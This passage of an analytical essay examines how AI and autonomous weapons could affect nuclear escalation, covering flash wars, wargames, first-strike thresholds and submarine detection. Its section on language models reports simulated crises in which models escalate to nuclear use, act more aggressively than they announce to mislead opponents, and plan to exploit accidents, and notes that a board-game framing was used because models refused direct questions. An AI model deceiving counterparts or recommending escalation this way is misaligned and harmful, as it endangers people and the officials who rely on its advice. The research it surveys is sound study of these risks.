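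The danger of an automatic system would depend greatly on what triggers it. Perimeter reportedly required both nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, so none of the famous false alarms would have triggered it. The system in the British experiment would fire when sensors detected a missile launch or aircraft, and that kind of evidence has been wrong many times. Lowther and McGiffin's concern about short warning times favors a trigger based on sensor warnings. If the United States wanted only to guarantee retaliation after its leaders were dead, it could use a trigger like Perimeter's or improve its arrangements for passing authority to surviving officials.

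A country with fewer weapons and less secure communications has more reason to want a Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as protection against an attack on themselves. The killing of Khamenei on the first day of the Iran war probably made fear of such an attack seem more reasonable.

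## How could AI and autonomous weapons change the speed of escalation?

AI could make a crisis escalate faster even if people keep control of every nuclear launch. It might leave leaders less time to think, let opposing weapons react to one another before anyone can step in, or make a government afraid of losing its nuclear forces to a first strike. The evidence on all three is thin. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about the overall effect, because militaries have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear operations.

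### Less time to decide, or more?

Militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent responds. Horowitz explains that this speed could make a government fear losing a conventional war before it had time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. A nuclear-armed government that watched American forces help to hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day could reasonably wonder how much of its own command system would survive a day of similar strikes.

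At a meeting of more than 60 specialists, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one participant argued that delay can itself calm a confrontation, because diplomacy goes through people and people are slow. The Cuban missile crisis supports this, since Kennedy wanted an air strike on the first day but had chosen a blockade by the sixth.

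Horowitz also gives the opposing case. War plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence, except perhaps where conventional and nuclear forces share a command system. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give leaders more time. Vaddi makes the same point in ChinaTalk and says even a few minutes would matter a lot.

In Blair's timetable for a missile attack, about three minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' report. If software did that work in seconds, the president would have nearly ten minutes to deliberate instead of the current seven or so. That is a large gain, but the president would have no more evidence by the deadline, because AI would not change the missiles' flight time or when they rise above the radars' horizon.

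AI might also improve the evidence. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a paper for the Federation's meeting, suggests combining the sensor data with intelligence on the enemy's readiness and submarine patrols. Slemon did something similar in 1960 when he asked where Khrushchev was. Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated systems. Horowitz is more cautious because developers don't have a large set of real nuclear attacks to train such software on and would have to use simulated ones. Officers would also lose the time AI saved if they distrusted a good system and checked everything by hand.

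AI could therefore add a few minutes to the last half-hour of a crisis but shorten the fighting before it by days. The lost days would probably matter more, because most crises since 1945 ended when leaders had time to learn something, change their minds or pass a message. Very few depended on decisions made in the minutes after a warning.

### Flash crash and flash war

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides escalate a fight faster than people can follow. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the dangers that writers commonly expect from military AI. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when one firm's automated program began selling a very large number of stock futures. High-frequency trading programs bought and quickly resold them, often to one another, while other programs reacted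 to the falling price by selling or leaving the market. The crash didn't require a malfunction, because each program was following its own rules. It ended after the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and most prices soon recovered.

Something similar could happen between armed drones or patrol boats programmed to return fire. If each reply is 20 per cent heavier than the attack it answers, the tenth reply is about six times as heavy as the first attack (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). In May 2025, India and Pakistan took roughly a day over each round. Ten rounds at that pace would have left more than a week for a telephone call or an American mediator, but at one round a minute they would take ten minutes.

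The comparison with the stock market has other weaknesses. A trading program can act across a whole market in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, while a drone has to fly to its target, can hit only what is in range and runs out of ammunition. Two robotic fleets might destroy each other in minutes, but their governments would still have to decide whether to send more or attack somewhere else. A flash war is therefore more likely to lead to a sudden, bloody trigger event than to a nuclear launch.

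The comparison with financial markets understates the danger of war in one respect. The exchange could pause trading, and the authorities later cancelled many of the most absurd trades, but nobody can pause a war between two states or undo its deaths.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

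The players' use of the settings resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Handing control to a machine can frighten an opponent because nobody can be sure what the machine will do. It is also a poor signal because, as Horowitz notes, a weapon's degree of autonomy is not directly observable. An opponent may therefore be harmed by an accident without ever having noticed the threat.

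RAND's researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. At Kargil in 1999, India forbade its aircraft to cross the Line of Control, and Pakistani officers could recognise this as restraint. An autonomous air defence system would do so only if someone had anticipated that case.

The wargame shows that this kind of escalation can happen, but a single exploratory game is not enough to estimate how often it would. RAND recommended running more games with other scenarios.

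### When nobody is on board

The best experimental evidence that uncrewed weapons could reduce escalation comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which acted as planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

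| What the teams did | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Showed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone chose responses such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They held back even though they worried about America's reputation. Only the three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended strikes. Seven teams is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be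 the ones assigned the crewed plane is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

A separate survey of 158 American officers, which also varied what happened to the pilot, produced the same pattern. Officers favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

In real crises, too, states have sometimes responded with more restraint when the aircraft shot down was a drone. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board would have made a big difference, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

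Lin-Greenberg's players were all on the American side and had no live opponent. He accepts that repeated drone losses could lead to a stronger response. In another of his wargames, he found that players may also be more willing to shoot down a drone in the first place. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about his later book, reports that leaders start confrontations more readily when they are not risking their own people, which makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense.

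Drones could make each incident between nuclear powers less likely to escalate but also make incidents more common. Whether they make war less likely depends on which effect is larger. If drones halved each incident's chance of escalating but tripled the number of incidents, the total risk would rise by half. The drone raids between India and Pakistan in May 2025 probably had both effects.

These results don't contradict RAND's, because Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk and their drones had remote pilots. People who learn that the enemy has destroyed a machine may decide that the loss isn't worth a war, but a weapon programmed to return fire does so without that decision. Replacing crews with autonomous weapons could therefore remove a reason to retaliate, because no crew would die, but it could also remove the time in which someone might decide not to.

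### The threshold for striking first

AI could also make a government more willing to attack first, by changing what it expects to lose. Suppose striking first would cost a country *a*, mainly because of the enemy weapons that survive and hit back, and being struck first would cost it *b*. If its leaders think the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, then waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Striking first is cheaper when

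*a* < *p* × *b*, or *p* > *a*/*b*

If *b* is 100 and a first strike would leave most of the enemy's missiles intact, *a* might be 80. Striking first would then be the better choice only if the leaders thought an attack more than 80 per cent likely. If AI helped them find many of those missiles and *a* fell to 40, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Leaders who thought an attack 60 per cent likely would wait in the first case and strike in the second, although they were no more afraid.

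The country whose missiles are easier to find may also become more willing to strike first. The harm it expects from striking first is still 80, but being struck first is now worse because it would have little left to retaliate or bargain with. If the harm from being struck first rises from 100 to 160, the country's threshold for striking first falls from an 80 per cent chance of being attacked to a 50 per cent chance.

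The formula reduces a nuclear war to one number and assumes that leaders compare expected losses. It allows only two choices, although a real government could also move its missiles, raise their readiness or call the enemy, and these alternatives make a first strike less attractive than the formula suggests. It also assumes that waiting does no harm if no attack comes, but a government that expected to lose a conventional war in the meantime might strike sooner.

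AI can lower the threshold for escalation even if it doesn't work very well, because that threshold depends on what leaders believe. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported this concern from specialists convened by RAND, who thought faster analysis and more data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

### Reciprocal fear

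So far *p* has been fixed, but each side's estimate of it depends partly on what it thinks the other side fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could lead two rational governments into a war that neither wanted.

He began with a series of probabilities: the chance that the enemy simply wants to attack, the chance that the enemy thinks we want to attack, the chance that the enemy thinks we think he wants to attack, and so on. If any one of these would lead the enemy to attack, the total chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…. If the first probability is 30 per cent and the second is 20 per cent, together they make an attack 44 per cent likely (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). That is far below a threshold of 80 per cent, but it exceeds a threshold of 40 per cent, which the first probability alone would not.

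Schelling was dissatisfied with this method because every term is a separate guess, unconnected to the others. He replaced it with a game in which each side scores 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 0.5 and the victim −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, because of irrationality, misjudgement or a mistake.

He expected the two sides' fears to feed each other and gradually raise the chance of war, but in this first model the governments either both held back or both attacked. If the chance of a mistaken attack is the same on each side, peace remains the best choice for both until that chance reaches 50 per cent. If the reward for a surprise attack and the victim's loss both rise to 0.9, the limit falls to 10 per cent.

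Better tools for finding enemy missiles could have a similar effect, because even a small risk of error could then lead both sides to attack. The model probably overstates how sudden the change would be, since it assumes that both governments know the exact chance of a mistake. Schelling also allowed that people might vaguely feel a situation was explosive and "respond by exploding", whether or not attacking was rational.

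### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

How far AI could make a first strike less dangerous for the attacker depends on whether it can find weapons that governments have hidden. Missile silos don't move, so their positions are already known, though destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are harder to find. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, mobile launchers are extremely hard to track for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy if the attacker has accurate, current data on their positions. Good missile defences would make a first strike easier, because they could intercept a few surviving missiles.

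AI can help follow moving targets by quickly combining data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors. Horowitz mentions sensors placed in narrow passages that submarines must use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But a launcher can still move after it is found. A truck travelling at 40 km an hour could be 20 km away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. To shorten this delay, Vaddi describes using conventional weapons that are already circling nearby and attack as soon as an order comes. That would also let an ordinary air campaign threaten nuclear forces, as Posen feared in the 1980s.

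An attacker also needs to find nearly everything at once. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). On average one would escape, carrying enough warheads to destroy many cities. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 100 mobile launchers, about five would survive on average. The notes on a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, make the same objection and add that defenders can use decoys, camouflage, tunnels and movement at night.

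This protection is much weaker for a country with few weapons. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker able to find a submarine 90 per cent of the time would have a 90 per cent chance of finding Britain's whole force at sea. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be the most tempted by automation. The countries most likely to automate out of fear of a disarming strike may therefore be those with the least money to test automated systems properly.

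Experts disagree most about submarines. Vaddi doesn't think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, though he says even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire is "profoundly worried". He doubts that anyone can keep hiding a vessel hundreds of feet long as detection improves, and is not confident of it even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new American missile submarines, because he thinks they are too important to give up.

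Horowitz thinks the obstacles to tracking submarines lie mostly outside AI. Underwater drones are small and short of power, signals travel badly through water, and covering even the known passages would take a huge number of sensors with better batteries than exist now. This is a good argument about software that analyses today's data, but it is weaker if AI speeds up the invention of better sensors and batteries, which the blogger pimpale considers the most dangerous route in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson made another sceptical argument in a 2019 article summarised by War on the Rocks. They said there were too few pictures of mobile launchers to teach a machine to tell them from commercial trucks. Their argument has probably weakened more than Horowitz's, because newer systems can learn from fewer examples.

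In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI could greatly affect nuclear stability even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. According to a review in Insight Turkey, he thinks the side hiding its forces will keep its advantage over the side searching for them, because more data cannot remove uncertainty and because the hiding side can use AI too. He describes "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false radio signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors and analysts.

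Such deception could make a first strike less attractive, since an attacker could never be sure it had found the real missiles. It could also be dangerous in a crisis. An enemy might mistake the movement of fake launchers for preparations to attack, and deceptive signals meant to confuse targeting could also confuse the systems that warn of a launch.

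## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Large language models threaten nuclear attack fairly often in simulated crises, but how often they carry one out depends heavily on the test. In a 2026 tournament, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. On policy questions about crisis escalation published the same year, models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took both tests, so the choice of models cannot explain the whole difference.

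The first results came in 2024, when *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues) put AI agents in charge of invented countries. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. The agents tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated US-China crisis, which offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

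### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran much longer crises. He had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

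In every turn, each player first assessed the situation and the opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from thirty options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers from −95 to 1,000 that Payne assigned to them for his analysis.

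The side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving that action one to three steps up the ladder. Only that player learned that the change was an accident.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

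| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude won the most games, eight of its twelve against other models, partly by misleading its opponents. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At levels between a nuclear test and a first nuclear strike, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements in only half of its turns.

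The ladder included eight ways to make a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring may explain part of it, because models gained territory by acting more forcefully than their opponents and got no reward for avoiding war, so a concession usually meant losing ground. But the scoring can't be the full explanation, because a symbolic gesture would have been hardly worse for a model than returning to the starting positions.

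Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, most of which were signals or threats. They de-escalated after 18 per cent of tactical nuclear uses according to the paper's main text, or 14 per cent (4 of 28) according to an appendix. These results are weak evidence about whether nuclear threats deter people, because a government that stands firm risks its country and the models risked only points.

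### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports applied the tournament's best-known figure, 95 per cent, to different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for nuclear signals, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* used it for nuclear weapons. Payne's paper makes both claims, reporting that both sides signalled in 95 per cent of games and that at least one side reached the tactical level in 95 per cent. Axios misreports another figure, 25 per cent, as the rate of de-escalation after an enemy used nuclear weapons, when it also includes de-escalation after nuclear signals and threats.

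The figure in the second claim is probably a little too high. It includes every action at 450 or above as tactical use, but two of the options above that level are threats. Three times, a model threatened the enemy's cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a weapon may have exploded in fewer than 20 games.

A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The average game contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If players chose an action at the tactical level or above one time in ten, independently each time, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9^31). The real rate per decision was not far from one in ten. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11 per cent of the time. The rate per decision is more useful for judging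 an adviser consulted once, but the rate per game matters more in a long crisis, because a single nuclear strike could be enough to start a nuclear war.

The same post criticises the accident rule. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times in 21 games, and Payne's totals for each model include them, which had a large effect on the results at the top of the escalation ladder. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated the actions it had chosen, which were a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Payne explains this in the text, although several of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war.

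Accidents that only escalate are a reasonable way to imitate a crisis. The Soviet crew that shot down a U-2 over Cuba made that crisis worse, and it is hard to think of an accident that calmed a confrontation. But such accidents are a bad way to measure what a model prefers, so they should not have been counted in the totals.

The models' behavior after their accidents may be more important. They could have explained publicly that an escalation was unintended, as India eventually did after its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. But Payne quotes all three models planning to take advantage of their accidents, for example by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

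### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without one, its median peak escalation level was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median was 900. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. Claude and Gemini were each about as aggressive, on average, with a deadline as without one.

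In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It made a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suspects that training gave the model a reluctance to escalate that gives way under enough pressure, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, as Payne acknowledges, so it is hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories. In the mineral scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. In another, according to the briefing, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of that scenario. A model that uses nuclear weapons after a briefing like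 this is partly following instructions.

But the briefing alone did not determine how a model acted. Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence about the enemy was only moderately reliable, and it went on to win. So the three models differ in how they respond to pressure, whether it comes from a deadline or from events in the scenario. A warning of a missile attack would create both kinds of pressure, and a model that had looked cautious in tests without time pressure might not be cautious then.

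### Eight models and 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models a very large number of short questions, whereas Payne studied a few long games. The researchers work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from building them. The team varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

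For escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force or the use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

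Even a model that recommended nuclear use in only 1.9 per cent of decisions would do so at least once in about 45 per cent of crises lasting 31 decisions, the average length of Payne's games. This assumes that each decision is independent.

The models were often inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get different advice on whether to threaten a nuclear attack. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers and shuffled the options each time. Less randomness would probably make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily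 better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. This may be prejudice, but it may also reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't distinguish bias from sound judgement about a country.

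Adding pressure to the wording had a smaller effect. One version of each escalation question said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

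Forcing a model to pick from a list can also distort its answer, so the team repeated a few questions with "None of the above" added. For arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. The finding that some models refuse arms control about 70 per cent of the time is therefore rather doubtful. For escalation, models chose the new option in only 12 of 64 answers, so those results are more reliable.

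Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends that anyone testing a model for government work repeat each question, shuffle the options and vary the country. It adds that passing such tests would not show that a model is ready to inform real decisions.

### The same question in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer. The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none. Launching destroys Beta and wins the game, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Alpha is losing in one scenario, level with Beta in another, and certain to win without launching in the third. The study ran each of nine models through every scenario thirty times in each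 of four languages.

The table shows how often five of them launched in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

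The Claude models were much more restrained in Japanese, and so was Gemini Pro when it was already winning. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched most of the time in every language tested.

The language a model reasons in seems to affect its decision to launch more than the language of the prompt. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt for the scenario in which Alpha was winning and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. But the instruction itself also had a large effect, because without it Sonnet launched only 40 per cent of the time in English.

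Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary carries memories of the atomic bombings. In Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral duty and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. But the word Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning, and other languages had effects that this idea doesn't explain. In French, Claude Sonnet no longer launched when it was winning, but Gemini Pro's launch rate in the same scenario rose from 53 to 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so its wording could account for some of the effect on the Claude models. The experiment is good evidence that testing a model in English can't establish how it will behave in other languages, but weaker evidence about why its behaviour differs.

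### Is it the model or the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had expected the players to escalate. The players made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players began using nuclear weapons after the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

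League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models' character. They ran each version only a few times, and their game, unlike Payne's, had no menu of moves and, at first, no set goals. GPT-5.2's record in the other experiments supports their suspicion.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 plays |
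| Payne, with a deadline | Reached it in 8 of 8 |
| Touchent, in English | Launched every time, in all three scenarios |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The same model can appear peaceful or aggressive depending on what the test rewards. But the game can't be the only cause, because different models behave differently in the same game. When Alpha was winning, GPT-5.2 launched every time in English and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose argument League and Dawson discuss, blame models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. That could explain why models in general tend to make threats, but it explains less well why two models probably trained on much of the same text behave so differently.

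Models may also respond differently to a game than to a real decision. Touchent presented the choice to launch a nuclear strike as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked about it directly. Results from games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a strike to an official who asked plainly. They may better predict how a model would respond to software that presents the same choice as a planning exercise.

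Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons high by historical standards, but real leaders since 1945 were not playing a scored game. People given the same escalation ladder and scoring might also use nuclear weapons in most games. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action too. Lamparth's experiment is the closest thing to a human comparison. Payne says it showed that models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which is stronger than the original wording. Touchent quotes the original as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

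Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested here. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the tactical level in 86 per cent of its games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The two tests are too different for these results to show an improvement. The still newer Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of Touchent's English runs when it was losing.

League and Dawson propose a small experiment to measure how much the game's design affects a model's behavior. It would change only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose their actions from a menu. A few hundred runs of one model in one scenario would be enough.

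## Does a human in the loop prevent a mistaken strike?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's action before the machine can complete it. In 2022 the United States promised to keep one for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTalk. People have caught some dangerous machine errors, but people in charge of automated weapons have also shot down an airliner and two friendly aircraft. Approval is a real check only when the person has evidence from outside the machine, knows how to use that evidence, and has the time and authority to refuse.

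SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that governments have no shared understanding of "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". The second term usually means that the machine acts unless a person stops it.

### Would a machine have started a war in 1962 or 1983?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* considers what might have happened if AI trained on the doctrine of the day had made the decisions in three Cold War crises. In 1962, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Cuba. No sensor could show that the missiles there lacked nuclear warheads, so the AI might have recommended destroying them before they were ready, as a precaution. In September 1983, it might have treated any reported attack as grounds for immediate retaliation, whereas Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with only five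 missiles. During Able Archer, it would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert, while Perroots advised waiting.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes a similar argument in "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in the journal *Survival* that the Russian-language outlet RTVI quotes at length. He thinks deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and that human doubt, fear and caution help keep it stable. He also argues that AI copes badly with anything new. His evidence includes the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and GPT-4's failure to explain its own reasoning. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that this is now the weakest part of his case.

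The cases also make people look better than they should, because in every one disaster was avoided and somebody made a good decision in the end. People had caused several of the dangers themselves. Soviet officers shot down a U-2 against Khrushchev's orders, and Arkhipov had to calm a captain who had probably just called for a nuclear torpedo. Most of Kennedy's advisers favoured bombing Cuba, as did Kennedy himself on the first day, so a machine's recommendation to bomb would have matched their view. The Cuban crisis is better evidence for giving a cautious president six days to think than for relying on human judgement in general.

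The two cases from 1983 depend on disputed history. Orlando writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, but Podvig thinks Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. Brookings credits Perroots with realising what was happening, but he advised against raising the alert partly because he hadn't seen the report of nuclear preparations in Poland. If software had delivered that report in November instead of December, it might have made an American alert more likely, even with Perroots still in the role of adviser.

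Programmers could also give a machine Petrov's reasons for doubt. One was the small number of missiles, and another was that the warning system was new and relatively untested, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out. Suppose an alarm in a crisis is 91 per cent likely to be real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, but half of all false alarms would show that few, then an alarm showing five or fewer is about 17 per cent likely to be real.

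But somebody has to think of the reason in advance. Few designers would have programmed NORAD's computers in 1960 to check whether Khrushchev was in New York. An enemy who learned the rule could also exploit it by firing five missiles first. Brookings itself accepts that very good AI might have shown restraint in these crises, perhaps more than some people would have. The historical argument is therefore strong against a machine that applies a fixed doctrine, but much weaker against one that checks its own evidence and advises a person who does the same.

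### The Vincennes had the right data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that the crew had misread the data from Aegis.

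The speed and height figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and the identification codes from the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

| | What the crew believed | What the inquiry or data tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | That of a fighter jet | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | Descending, perhaps to attack | 10,000 feet and climbing |
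| Identification signal | A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | A steady civilian code |

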